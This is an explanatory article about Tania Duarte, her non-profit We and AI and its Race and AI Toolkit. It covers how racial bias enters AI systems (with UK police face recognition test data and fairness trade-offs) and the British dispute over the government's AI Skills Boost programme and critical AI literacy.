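# Tania Duarte and We and AI's Race and AI Toolkit

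## Tania Duarte, We and AI and the Race and AI Toolkit

Tania Duarte is the founder of We and AI, a British volunteer non-profit that works to widen public understanding of artificial intelligence (AI). Its Race and AI Toolkit explains how racial bias gets into AI systems and how the systems then reproduce it. Toolkits in this field usually combine explanations, examples, questions or exercises for people who want to act on a problem. The subject fits Duarte's larger campaign for AI literacy, the knowledge and skills people need to understand, use and judge AI systems. She wants AI literacy to cover social inequalities as well as how the technology works.

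The toolkit's date, authors, format, contents and intended readers are unknown, and so is whether We and AI still keeps it online. It is not among the key projects listed in Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *We and AI*, a British research directory entry last modified on 30 September 2026. The omission means little, because the list is short and also leaves out Living with AI, a free online course that We and AI made with the Scottish Government, according to Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia's *We must act on AI literacy to protect public power*.

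### From marketing to AI literacy

Before working in AI, Duarte spent 30 years in consultancy, business and marketing management, later in technology companies and start-ups, according to her biography in Tech Policy Press' *Tania Duarte*. She was head of marketing and communications at FutureLearn, an online course platform, and chief marketing officer at TPX Impact, a digital consultancy. She has an MBA and a diploma in digital business leadership.

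Duarte explained why she changed direction in an episode of the podcast We Get Real AF, *Tania Duarte, Co-Founder of We & AI*. The episode is undated, but she mentions the COVID-19 response and a newly announced Global Partnership on AI, which places it around mid-2020. She had spent about four years teaching business leaders how to bring AI into their companies, and had grown uneasy about urging people to adopt technology for its own sake. The tipping point was a set of case studies in which AI had amplified bias against women. She had assumed that equality for women was slowly improving, but now saw that it could reverse very quickly and that hardly anyone seemed to have noticed. She gave six months' notice and began planning a non-profit that could use her marketing skills.

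Duarte's attention turned first to gender and soon after to race. She told the podcast's hosts that the cases about women had turned out to be "just the tip of the iceberg", and several of her examples concerned skin colour. She compared learning about AI to the way many people were then responding to systemic racism, by moving past the idea that it is enough not to be racist oneself. Asked what inspired her, she spoke of the women in machine learning, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who were being abused on social media for speaking out about racial bias. Duarte was therefore already thinking about race in We and AI's first months, whenever the toolkit itself was made.

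In the same interview, she said that she could not code and would not call herself an AI expert. Her outside roles since then have been mostly in ethics, education and public engagement. She joined the founding editorial board of *AI and Ethics*, a Springer journal, in 2020, according to Computer Weekly's *Women in UK Tech Rising Stars 2024* (2024), and later edited a collection for the journal on the ethics of AI hype. She also sits on a working group of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers that writes technical standards. The group's project, P7015, covers data and AI literacy, skills and readiness. She is also a lead for the Royal Society of Arts' Responsible AI Network and for TLA Tech for Disability, according to a biography from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. She formerly advised the institute on public engagement.

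Accounts differ on whether she started We and AI alone. Most of her biographies call her the "founder", the podcast's title calls her "co-founder", and Computer Weekly's profile uses both terms. None of them names another founder.

### What We and AI does

We and AI started in 2020, and its address is in Hammersmith, west London. Volunteers do the work, and Duarte spoke in the podcast about the time and expertise they give for free. Mapping the Arts and Humanities describes the organisation's purpose as greater public input into decisions about "if and how AI is used", which includes whether to use AI at all as well as how to use it well.

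We and AI most wants to reach those who are least represented in AI data and in decisions about AI, and those who have the most to lose from automation. Duarte explained why in 2020 with an example from her own trade, advertisements that follow a person from one website to the next. She rather liked them. She found them easier to resist because she knew they relied on cookies, small files that record a person's browsing, and an unwise purchase was unlikely to ruin her. A woman with less money who did not know about cookies might see the same dress advertised repeatedly, take it as a sign that she was meant to have it, and go into debt to buy it.

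Duarte also includes people at work in her idea of "the public". Employees of companies that build or buy AI are also patients, residents and perhaps parents, and she thought they had a responsibility to ask questions at work. She suggested starting with small questions, such as whether the company has ethical principles and what they mean for the current project. Asking whether anyone should build the product at all takes more confidence, and she expected people to reach that question gradually. She also told business listeners that a biased product is badly made, because a model that gets one group of people wrong does not work properly. This is a shrewd argument for a commercial audience, though it leaves out products that do exactly what their buyers want and still harm people.

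She was also careful not to sound hostile to technology. Her favourite example of a good use was a United Nations project in Uganda that used speech recognition to pick out the main themes from calls to local radio stations, so that aid programmes could respond to people's worries. She included such cases because people who have only heard frightening stories about AI tend to disengage, and she wanted them to help decide what it should be for.

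We and AI has since broadened its work. Living with AI, the Scottish course, was written for the average reading age in Scotland, clearly to reach people beyond the usual readers of technology policy. The organisation also runs community workshops in which people deliberate about AI, researches the harms of chatbots, and has a framework, "Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining", for challenging the idea that AI's spread is inevitable. Its partners include the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, the Royal Society, several universities, and two British regulators, Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office.

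Advocacy is a growing part of We and AI's public work. In the summer of 2025 it joined a campaign for public investment in AI literacy, with an open letter to the Prime Minister and two other ministers. Davies (2025), in *Open Letter to the UK Government*, describes how it came out of meetings of charities and civil society groups after the government announced a drive for technical AI skills. Early in 2026 Duarte and nine co-authors returned to the subject in Computer Weekly's *The UK government's AI skills programme betrays UK workers* and invited readers to submit material to We and AI's hub of critical AI literacy resources.

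Its most visible project is probably Better Images of AI, a free library of pictures for illustrating articles and talks about AI. The library gives editors an alternative to the glowing brains, humanoid robots and heavy use of blue in stock photography. We and AI coordinates it with the BBC's research and development department and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge; AIhub's *Tania Duarte* also mentions a worldwide community of academics, activists, institutes and artists. One picture, Alina Constantin's *Handmade A.I*, shows two green playing cards with the letters A and I in calligraphy over altered photographs of human mouths. The Leverhulme Centre's *AI and Responsible Journalism Toolkit*, a separate resource for journalists, public relations specialists and researchers, reuses the picture under a licence that lets anyone do so with credit to the artist.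 The library reflects Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia's argument that science fiction fills the gap when people lack facts about AI, and that the resulting stories shape what people fear and what governments regulate. That seems plausible, although their essay doesn't test whether a different picture changes anyone's mind.

### The basic terms

Duarte deliberately uses the term "AI" loosely. In the 2020 interview she applied it to any data-driven technology that handles too many inputs, in too complex a way, for a human to do the same work. She knew that specialists disagree about where automation stops and AI starts, but thought the consequences for people mattered much more. An advantage of the loose definition is that it includes systems that look nothing like robots. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia give two British examples: a discriminatory algorithm that the Home Office, the interior ministry,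 dropped, and the algorithm that graded A-levels, the school-leaving exams, during the pandemic until the government backed down. The drawback is that a grading formula and a chatbot go wrong in quite different ways, so a lesson about one may not help much with the other.

In the same essay, Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia define AI literacy as the skills to understand, analyse and evaluate the uses and effects of AI. They borrow a six-level pyramid from Ng and colleagues, who reviewed 30 articles in 2021 and placed "know" at the bottom and "create" at the top. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia want the public to be able to reach the two lowest levels, knowing and understanding, which require little technical skill and no programming. They also say any course must cover AI's social effects alongside the technology. We and AI now prefers the phrase "critical AI literacy", which also includes asking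 whether, when and how anyone should use AI, who decides, and who gains or loses.

Training data are the examples from which an AI system learns patterns. Duarte illustrated this with a program that identified dogs in photographs. Wolves tended to appear against snow in the training pictures, so the program learned to treat snow as a sign of a wolf and labelled some dogs standing in snow as wolves. It picked up this pattern from the pictures, not from a rule written by a programmer, and had no knowledge of animals with which to correct it.

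Racial bias in an AI system is a systematic difference in its errors, results or effects that disadvantages people of some racial groups. Duarte gave an example from early in the pandemic, when handheld thermometers suddenly became common. Image-recognition software labelled the device as a thermometer or digital equipment when it was in a white hand, but as a gun when it was in a dark-skinned hand.

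The definition covers effects as well as errors, and police use of facial recognition shows why. Duarte separated two complaints about it. The first is that the software matches darker-skinned faces less accurately, which better engineering might fix. The second would remain even if the software made no mistakes, because it concerns which neighbourhoods the police choose to watch and what kind of justice system people face after a match.

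That remaining trouble comes from structural inequality, which means lasting differences in treatment and opportunity that result from how institutions work and need no one's ill will. Suppose, for example, that a grocer and a baker each want a new assistant. The grocer throws away every application with an African or Asian name on it. This is prejudice, and an unprejudiced grocer would end it. The baker is scrupulously fair, but the bakery has always recruited by asking its staff whether they have a friend or relative who needs work. Nearly all the staff are white, as are most of their friends and relatives, so the next assistant will very probably be white too. Replacing the baker would not change this unless the bakery also changed how it recruits.

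After twenty years, both shops' personnel files would list almost only white recruits. A program that learned from either file what a successful applicant looks like would pick up much the same pattern, and no one could tell from the data which employer had meant harm.

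## How racial bias enters AI systems and is reproduced

A program trained on the baker's personnel file would pick up bias from that data. Bias can also enter earlier, when someone decides what the program is for, or later, when people act on its results. The extent to which better engineering would help depends on where the bias entered.

### The problem and the data

British police forces have often used computers to predict who is likely to commit violence rather than to find people who would benefit from help. Computer Weekly's *UK police forces ‘supercharging racism’ with predictive policing* describes the Metropolitan Police's "gangs violence matrix", which gave individuals risk scores until the force largely dismantled it over its racist effects. An Essex Police model uses data on people's associates and treats mental health problems or drug use as markers of criminality. A youth service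 could use much of the same information to decide whom to offer support, a change of purpose that engineers can't achieve by making risk scores more accurate.

Gaps in the data are often easier to deal with. In *Technology and systemic racism*, Catalyst, a British organisation that campaigned on technology and social justice, gives the example of AI models for conditions such as skin cancer, which often do worse for Black patients because the training pictures overwhelmingly show white skin. Collecting more pictures of dark skin, with reliable diagnoses, is slow and expensive, but it is a technical task that should fix much of the problem.

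More data from bakeries that recruit through friends and relatives would not help with the baker, because it would only reinforce the pattern the program had already learned. Deleting the applicants' race would not be enough either, because other details can act as proxies, or stand-ins, for it. A postcode can be a proxy for race where people of different races live in different neighbourhoods. According to Catalyst, Durham Police reportedly decided to stop using postcodes in a predictive model after critics argued that they perpetuated stereotypes about neighbourhoods.

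### Choosing what to predict

Designers also use proxies for the thing they want to predict, and the best-known example comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined commercial software that hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The study compared the software's scores with the diagnoses and test results of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital, to check whether patients with the same score were equally ill. Black patients at the score that automatically qualified them for extra care had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score.

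The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Patients who had received too little treatment therefore looked healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients picked for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

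When the researchers and the software's maker tried a version that predicted health as well as cost, their measure of the bias fell by 84%. Predicting cost more accurately would have left the bias in place. The change was technically easy once someone had questioned what the software was predicting.

American medicine has since changed some of its other formulas. One estimated kidney function and raised the result for Black patients, which made them less likely to be referred to a specialist. In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a formula without race. The US health department issued a broader rule in 2024, requiring health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by their decision tools. In Britain, ROTA's *Race and AI*, an invitation to a racial-equality webinar in April 2026, still cites the cost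 example as a reason for concern.

### Testing

An average error rate can hide a very poor result for one group. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. None of the programs misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

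British police use face recognition differently, to identify an unknown person. An officer submits a still picture, perhaps from a security camera, and the software compares it with the custody photographs in the Police National Database. It gives each comparison a similarity score and lists the best matches. Police can also set a threshold, the minimum score a photograph needs to appear on the list.

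The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the database's software, made by Cognitec, for the Home Office. The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, to search about 180,000 real custody photographs, split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. When a volunteer's own photograph was in the collection and the laboratory set no threshold, the software put it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, so the results could hardly differ between groups.

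The differences appeared in searches for volunteers who were not in the collection, where any match was wrong. The table gives the percentage of these searches that produced a false match. Its second column shows how often the software correctly identified people who were in the collection.

| Threshold | Right person found, all groups | False match: white | False match: Asian | False match: Black | False match: Black women |
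|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black people was more than a hundred times the rate for white people. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were so few false matches for white people, but the gap is much too large to be chance. The rate also varied widely among Black people, and was only 0.4% for Black men.

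Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated the false matches, but the software then missed more people who were in the collection. The misses were also uneven, with the software finding 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of white subjects and 87% of Black subjects. The people who set the threshold therefore decide how much of the bias affects the public, and in what form.

Live face recognition compares people's faces with a watchlist as they walk past a camera. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested one such system on film of the same volunteers walking through crowds in London and Cardiff. The laboratory judged the system equitable at a threshold of 55, on the system's own scale, because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. But that setting produced only seven false alerts,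 from one Asian and two Black volunteers, which the laboratory acknowledged was too few to reveal a difference. Although the result is good evidence that false alerts are rare at 55, it does little to show that they affect all groups equally. At 45, which produced 48 false alerts, the rate was 3.5% for Black volunteers and 0.12% for white ones.

The size of the watchlist also affected the verdict. At a threshold of 50, the laboratory called the system inequitable with 18,000 faces on the list and equitable with 1,800. It assumed that a list one-tenth the size would produce one-tenth of the false alerts, which cuts the expected rate for Black women from about 1 in 375 to 1 in 3,750, within the police guidance of less than 1 in 1,000. The ratio between the false alert rates for Black women and everyone else stays the same. The test is therefore reasonable for judging how often the police stop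 someone by mistake, but poor for judging whether those mistakes fall more heavily on some groups.

Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that differences between groups also persist in the US government's tests of newer face recognition software, even as the leading products change.

Chatbots are harder to test, because they do so many jobs that no single error rate describes them. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai and colleagues, 2025) used a method from psychology to test eight models trained to avoid offensive answers. The models matched words with social groups and chose between imaginary people for different roles. They generally appeared unbiased when asked directly, but in these tasks they produced widespread stereotypes, including associations between race and criminality.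 Direct questions can therefore miss a model's biases. Companies have since replaced those models several times, so the results don't measure bias in current ones.

### Deployment

False matches in the police database mostly put people at risk who are not in the submitted picture, because someone whose old custody photograph looks similar can become a suspect. Who is at risk depends partly on whom the police are searching for, since most false matches come from the same demographic group as the person in the picture.

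The National Physical Laboratory estimated the size of this effect at a lenient threshold of 0.70. If the people in the submitted pictures were representative of the population of England and Wales, Black men would make up 5% of those wrongly placed first on the list. If they were representative of the people police arrest, Black men would make up 16%, even with the same software. The share for Black women would fall from 15% to 9%, because police arrest far fewer women than men. These estimates give some support to Duarte's point that perfect matching would leave open the question of whom the police choose to watch.

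According to the campaign group Liberty (2025), documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council show that police had known about the software's bias for more than a year. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, revealed that forces had successfully pressed to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

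Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* found that the database was running version 5.5 of the software when version 5.9 was available. Cognitec said its upgrades had significantly reduced bias. According to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, the Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant bias". As the test of the live system shows, that result is only reassuring if there were enough false matches to compare.

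Police inspectors were still finding problems a year later, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). They reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead and could not serve as evidence. Police had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, which exposed people who should not have been in the database to false matches. Management is responsible for training staff and deleting photographs, and a better algorithm would not fix failures in either. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promised new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog.

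Private companies can make similar mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how staff at an American retailer confronted customers and searched an 11-year-old girl because of false matches. These were more common in shops serving mainly Black and Asian communities. Regulators banned the company from using face recognition in its shops for five years, citing poor safeguards as well as the errors.

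### Feedback loops

A feedback loop begins when a system's results shape the data its later results depend on. Amnesty International's *Automated Racism* (2025) argues that this is happening in British policing. It found that at least 33 forces had used predictive tools, 32 to predict where crime will happen and 11 to assess individuals. Amnesty argues that police have long stopped and searched some communities more than others, so their records make those communities look more criminal. The tools then send officers back to the same places, where they make more stops and produce more records.

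A House of Lords committee had described the same "vicious circle" in 2022, according to Computer Weekly. The committee reasoned that police detect a higher proportion of crimes where there are more officers, and that the tool treats a higher detection rate as a higher crime rate. The government rejected most of the committee's findings and said there was already "a comprehensive network of checks and balances".

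The National Police Chiefs' Council replied to Amnesty that forces have limited resources and that the public expects them to concentrate on the areas with the most reported crime. It said visible patrols in these areas deter violence. It also acknowledged stop and search can be harmful, particularly to Black people, and pointed to its plan for tackling racial bias.

The two sides are partly talking about different records. Burglary victims usually call the police whether or not a patrol was nearby, but officers mostly find knives or cannabis where they search people. A tool that relies on victims' reports should therefore be much less prone to a feedback loop than one that relies on stop and search.

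To see how the loop works, suppose two invented districts, Northside and Southside, each have 100 offences a month. For historical reasons, 60% of patrols go to Northside and 40% to Southside, and police record offences in proportion to patrols, 60 in Northside and 40 in Southside. If a program then allocates each month's patrols in proportion to the previous month's records, the split stays at 60 to 40 indefinitely, and a Northside offender remains 50% more likely to be recorded than a Southside one.

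Now suppose the force wants to concentrate on the worst area, and the program allocates patrols in proportion to the square of each district's recorded offences. The squares are 3,600 and 1,600, so Northside gets 69% of the patrols. The next records show 69 offences in Northside and 31 in the other district, which raises Northside's share to about 84%. A month later it gets 96%, although nobody in either district has changed their behaviour.

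An engineer could break this loop by counting offences per patrol, which would show that the districts are the same. This works only because the example specifies exactly how recorded crime depends on patrols. A real force would have to estimate the relationship, perhaps by surveying residents about crimes they never reported. The example also leaves out deterrence, which is a large part of the police chiefs' case. If the extra patrols prevented crime in Northside, its records would rise more slowly or fall.

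### When two kinds of fairness conflict

Even with good data, people may disagree about what a fair result looks like. Imagine that a landlord uses a program to predict which tenants will fall behind with the rent. There are two groups of 100 tenants. In the first, where wages are lower, 50 will fall behind, and in the second 20 will.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants who will fall behind | 50 | 20 |
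| Tenants the program flags | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged correctly | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged wrongly | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reliable tenants flagged wrongly | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 80, or 5% |

The landlord can say that the program is fair because 80% of its flags are correct in both groups. A reliable tenant in the first group can answer that it is unfair because she was four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a reliable tenant in the second. Both figures are correct. The program could equalise this risk at 20% by wrongly flagging another 12 reliable tenants in the second group, but then only half of that group's flags would be correct.

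Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the conflict is general. Let *p* be the share of a group who will fall behind, *v* the share of flags that are correct, and *t* the share of those falling behind whom the program catches. The share of reliable tenants flagged wrongly is then

*p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *t*.

If *v* and *t* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the wrongful-flag rates must differ too, unless the program never flags a reliable tenant. Engineers cannot remove this conflict by writing better code. Somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters more, and that probably depends on what happens to the people flagged. A mistaken flag does little harm if it leads to an offer of debt advice, but a reliable tenant has a much stronger complaint if it leads to eviction.

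The difference in *p* may itself come from faulty records. In the Northside example, the records would show 50% more crime in one district than in the other, even though the true rates were equal. Correcting the records would remove that conflict. The tenants' difference, however, is real, and only a change in wages or rents would reduce it.

### Are algorithms easier to correct than people?

Mullainathan, who worked with Obermeyer on the health study, took a hopeful view in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019). He had earlier helped send thousands of invented job applications to American employers, and applicants with white-sounding names received 50% more replies. That experiment was laborious and offered no obvious way to change the minds of the people reading the applications. The health software was much easier to examine, and its makers could change what it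 predicted.

The aftermath of *Gender Shades* supports him, since publicity seems to have mattered as well as technical skill. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the three companies' programs and found that errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. They also tested Amazon's program, which the first study had left out, and found that it was wrong about darker-skinned women 31% of the time.

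A teaching toolkit from UOC, the Open University of Catalonia, takes a much stronger structural view, that digital racism is one of the ways the system sustains racial hierarchies rather than a flaw in it. This explains why bias turns up in so many places, and why institutions may tolerate it when it suits them. But it goes too far as a general account. If racial bias were inseparable from the technology, companies could not have reduced it so quickly after an audit, and changing the health software's target would not have removed most of its bias.

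But Mullainathan's argument holds only if a system's owner is willing to be audited and wants to correct what the audit finds. The fault in the British police database was measurable, and a newer version of its software was available. Police knew about the bias by the end of 2024, but inspectors were still reporting it in November 2026.

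## Why Duarte wants AI literacy to address structural inequality

If British police face recognition software wrongly identifies someone, that person needs to know who chose the software, how to object, and how the bias arose. Duarte thinks AI literacy should cover all of this, but that most AI training covers very little of it.

### What critical AI literacy adds

The 2025 open letter to the government, which Duarte helped to improve, defines critical AI literacy more fully than We and AI's home page does. As *Critical AI literacy for all* (Davies, 2025) explains, critical AI literacy goes beyond technical training to include the social and environmental effects of particular technologies and "the structural forces that shape them".

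Suppose the scrupulously fair baker buys a program to rank job applicants. The program learned from the bakery's personnel file, and it rejects a woman called Amina.

A course in using AI tools would show Amina how to improve her next application with a chatbot and rehearse for an interview. The government offers this kind of help in Barnsley, South Yorkshire (Cabinet Office, *Barnsley residents to get practical AI training to help them find work*, 2026). A course on how models work would teach her that the program learned from past recruits, nearly all of them white, and that it might be using her postcode as a proxy for race. She might then suspect that a better-written application wouldn't help.

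A course in critical AI literacy would also prompt her to ask who decided to use the program, whether a person checked its results and whether it had rejected other applicants from her neighbourhood. She would learn where to complain. She might also find out that the bakery recruits through friends and relatives, which would probably keep her out even if the baker scrapped the program.

These kinds of knowledge overlap. Amina can't ask good questions about training data without knowing what training data are. She also still needs a job, so she may well want the chatbot's help.

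Other organisations have similar ideas. *Building Civic Strength for an AI Era* (2026), from the American research institute Data & Society, presents AI as a part of civic life in which people have rights and can act together. It also notes little agreement on what "AI literacy" means, which helps explain why people who say they support it can want quite different courses.

### The argument

In her articles, Duarte argues roughly that people and institutions decide how AI affects a society, and that those it is most likely to harm have the least say in these decisions. Learning to use a tool, she argues, does not teach anyone how to challenge it. She concludes that AI literacy should cover power and inequality as well as technology.

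The claim about people and institutions is the easiest to defend. Much of the bias in the American health software came from the designers' choice of what to predict. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia call for a "sociotechnical perspective", which means studying a system together with the people who build it, buy it and live with its results.

The articles have less evidence that the people most at risk have the least say. Carmi, Duarte and colleagues write in *The Real Cost of the UK’s ‘Free AI Training for All’* (2026) that harm falls hardest on "the most disempowered", but they don't compare how much influence different groups have. The open letter cites a survey in which fewer than 25% of people felt that decisions about AI represented their views and values. That figure is for the whole population, so it can't show who has the least influence.

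Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia give a better example of how people can lose their say without noticing. In 2023 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, asked people to pick AI's greatest risks from a list of nine. The most common choices were that AI would take jobs (45%), that people would lose creativity and problem-solving skills (35%) and that humans would lose control of AI (34%). Whoever wrote the list had more influence over the findings than any of the people who answered, because environmental damage wasn't on it and so couldn't appear in the results as a public concern.

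In support of the claim about tools, Carmi and colleagues argue that the government's courses leave out people's rights, how to negotiate over AI's use, and whether to use it at all. Skill with tools may also go out of date quickly. *AI training in the UK*, published by UKSG, an association for librarians and publishers, argues that most people no longer need complicated prompts and that AI companies profit from making their products effortless to use. By contrast, an earlier version of We and AI's home page said that the key principles people need to know stay the same as the technology changes. That is probably true of questions such as who is responsible for a mistake. But using a tool can also make people more critical, since someone who catches a chatbot inventing a reference learns something about when to trust it.

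The last step, from knowledge to power, is the weakest. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia say that people who understand AI can organise and bring successful legal challenges, and they cite the Home Office algorithm and the A-level grades. Neither case needed a public course, because campaigners and lawyers took on the Home Office, and pupils could see that their grades were lower than their teachers had predicted. Amina, however, may not know that a program rejected her. If literacy gives people power, it probably matters most in cases like hers, where nobody will complain unless they know what to ask.

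Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia also cite a study in which a media literacy programme made teenagers more likely to say they intended to take part in civic life. They reasonably "suppose" that AI literacy could have a similar effect. But they end by calling the benefits "proven", and a study of teenagers' intentions after a different kind of course doesn't prove them.

The argument applies to racial inequality, but these articles are mostly about power, the public and marginalised communities, and contain very little about race. The Race and AI Toolkit would be the natural place for Duarte to apply the argument to race. Its stated purpose fits, as do her remarks about systemic racism in the 2020 podcast, but the connection is an inference because the articles don't mention the toolkit.

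Educating the public could also relieve companies and regulators of too much responsibility. Policy Connect, a cross-party think tank, reported that people at one of its parliamentary roundtables thought it unrealistic to expect every citizen to manage AI's risks, especially when 13 to 19 million adults live in digital poverty. They wanted the government to provide general protection through regulation, perhaps with quality marks for safe products.

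This objection applies to Duarte's example of the woman who kept seeing the same dress, because a rule against such advertising would protect her whether or not she knew what a cookie was. It applies less to the later articles. Carmi and colleagues complain that the government is promoting technology companies without promising to regulate or scrutinise them in return, so they plainly don't want education to replace regulation. An inspector of hiring software would probably help Amina more than a course would. But inspectors need complaints to investigate and voters willing to pay for the work, and a better-informed public could supply both.

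### The dispute over AI Skills Boost

The British government's AI Council gave similar advice in 2021, when it recommended teaching the public about AI. According to Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia, the national strategy that followed dropped every recommendation on public AI literacy. Davies writes that the skills drive the Prime Minister announced on 9 June 2025 relied on partnerships with industry. Davies works for Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI. He drafted the open letter responding to the skills drive, and Duarte was one of its 70 signatories.

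The letter was fairly conciliatory. Its signatories welcomed the government's £187 million investment in digital skills and AI education, and asked for critical AI literacy programmes alongside it for everyone, including parents, older people and marginalised communities. They wanted course materials that didn't depend on particular companies or products. They suggested working through libraries and community groups, and gave Finland's Elements of AI and Scotland's Living with AI as models. They also asked for a meeting.

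The official reply was encouraging. Davies (2025), in *Response to Open Letter on Prioritising AI Literacy for All Citizens*, quotes a letter of 28 August from Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI, who agreed that being ready for AI "requires more than technical training" and said that officials would arrange a meeting, but they never did. Duarte and her co-authors later wrote in Computer Weekly that the government had "rescinded" the offer. Davies (2026), in *Digital Skills*, writes that ministers changed jobs and nobody arranged the meeting despite his reminders, which sounds more like neglect than a decision to withdraw.

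In January 2026 the UK government expanded the programme, now called AI Skills Boost, and raised its target from 7.5 million to 10 million workers by 2030, according to its *AI Skills Boost explainer* (2026). Any adult can take the free online courses, some of which last less than 20 minutes, and earn a virtual badge. The courses teach people to use AI for work such as drafting text and administrative tasks.

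The UK government's reasons for the programme were mainly economic. Its *Free AI training for all* reported that only 21% of workers felt confident using AI at work and that one in six businesses was using it in mid-2025. Ministers wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country. They also set up a unit to study AI's effects on jobs, advised by a panel that included a trade union leader.

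Duarte and her co-authors objected first to the course providers. All 14 courses that counted towards the badge came from big American organisations and taught people to use those organisations' products, which the critics thought would make Britain more dependent on them. The wider AI Skills Hub website is more varied. FE Week's *AI skills hub risks copy and paste of past failure* mentions an Alan Turing Institute course on the mathematics of machine learning, though few beginners looking for a free badge are likely to choose it.

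The critics also complained about the cost to the public. This complaint is weaker, because the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), that the companies deliver the courses at no cost to the government. The website cost about £4 million. The companies' influence is a better reason to worry, since free training is also good marketing, and Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia had already warned that technology companies could use courses to turn learners into customers.

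The complaints about quality were well founded. Computer Weekly reported that Skills England, the government's skills agency, had checked only 14 of the 595 courses against its standard. Some of the rest were ten years old or no longer existed, and 60% charged a fee. Lovelace's *UK government is embroiled in controversy over flagship AI training hub* found that one course taught British workers about "fair use", an American copyright rule that doesn't apply in Britain. The company that made the course said it had never agreed to have it listed on the site. The government took the course down for review.

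Narayan answered some of the criticism in Parliament in January 2026, saying that the training would cover responsible and ethical use. On the same day, Narayan promised to include AI literacy across the school curriculum and pointed to an £11.9 million digital inclusion fund that had paid for 85 community-led projects in England, some of them teaching AI skills. These measures are closer to what the signatories had asked for, but the fund was due to close that March. Responsible use is also narrower than critical AI literacy. A manager could learn not to paste customers' details into a chatbot and still never consider whether to let software reject job applicants.

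It is hard to tell from the government's figures what people have learned. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the programme delivered more than a million courses between June 2025 and January 2026, and that the Hub had 65,965 registered learners by late April. PwC UK, the consultancy that runs the Hub, counted only about 2,000 users in the Hub's first seven months, so people must have taken most of those courses elsewhere. One person can also take several courses.

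Practical training can reduce inequality too, and the critics give this too little weight. The Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders to gain practical AI* (2026) describes four projects in Barnsley that will share more than £800,000. One will take mobile training units to hospital and care staff. Another will help 140 people, most of them aged 40 or over, use AI for quotes, tenders and safety paperwork. A care worker who can't use AI may lose out to a colleague who can, and a discussion of corporate power won't help her much with that.

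Job applications are a harder case. If every applicant learns to write a better letter with a chatbot, there will still be the same number of jobs. Training helps people who would otherwise fall behind those already using chatbots, but it won't get Amina past a program that marks her down for her postcode.

The 2025 letter allowed for both kinds of teaching. By February 2026 Duarte and her co-authors had hardened their position. They wrote in Computer Weekly that focusing on practical skills "harms the economy" because money goes abroad to big technology companies. They didn't weigh this against what British workers and firms might gain from using those companies' products. Some of the same people opened a new letter for signature, this time about AI literacy for "all people" rather than "all citizens".

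The government has since moved closer to the critics' position on sovereignty, at least in its other funding. In October 2026 Narayan said that Britain could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas", according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which announced another £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies. The government's newest training projects are still mostly about using AI at work.

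### Hype, inevitability and catastrophe

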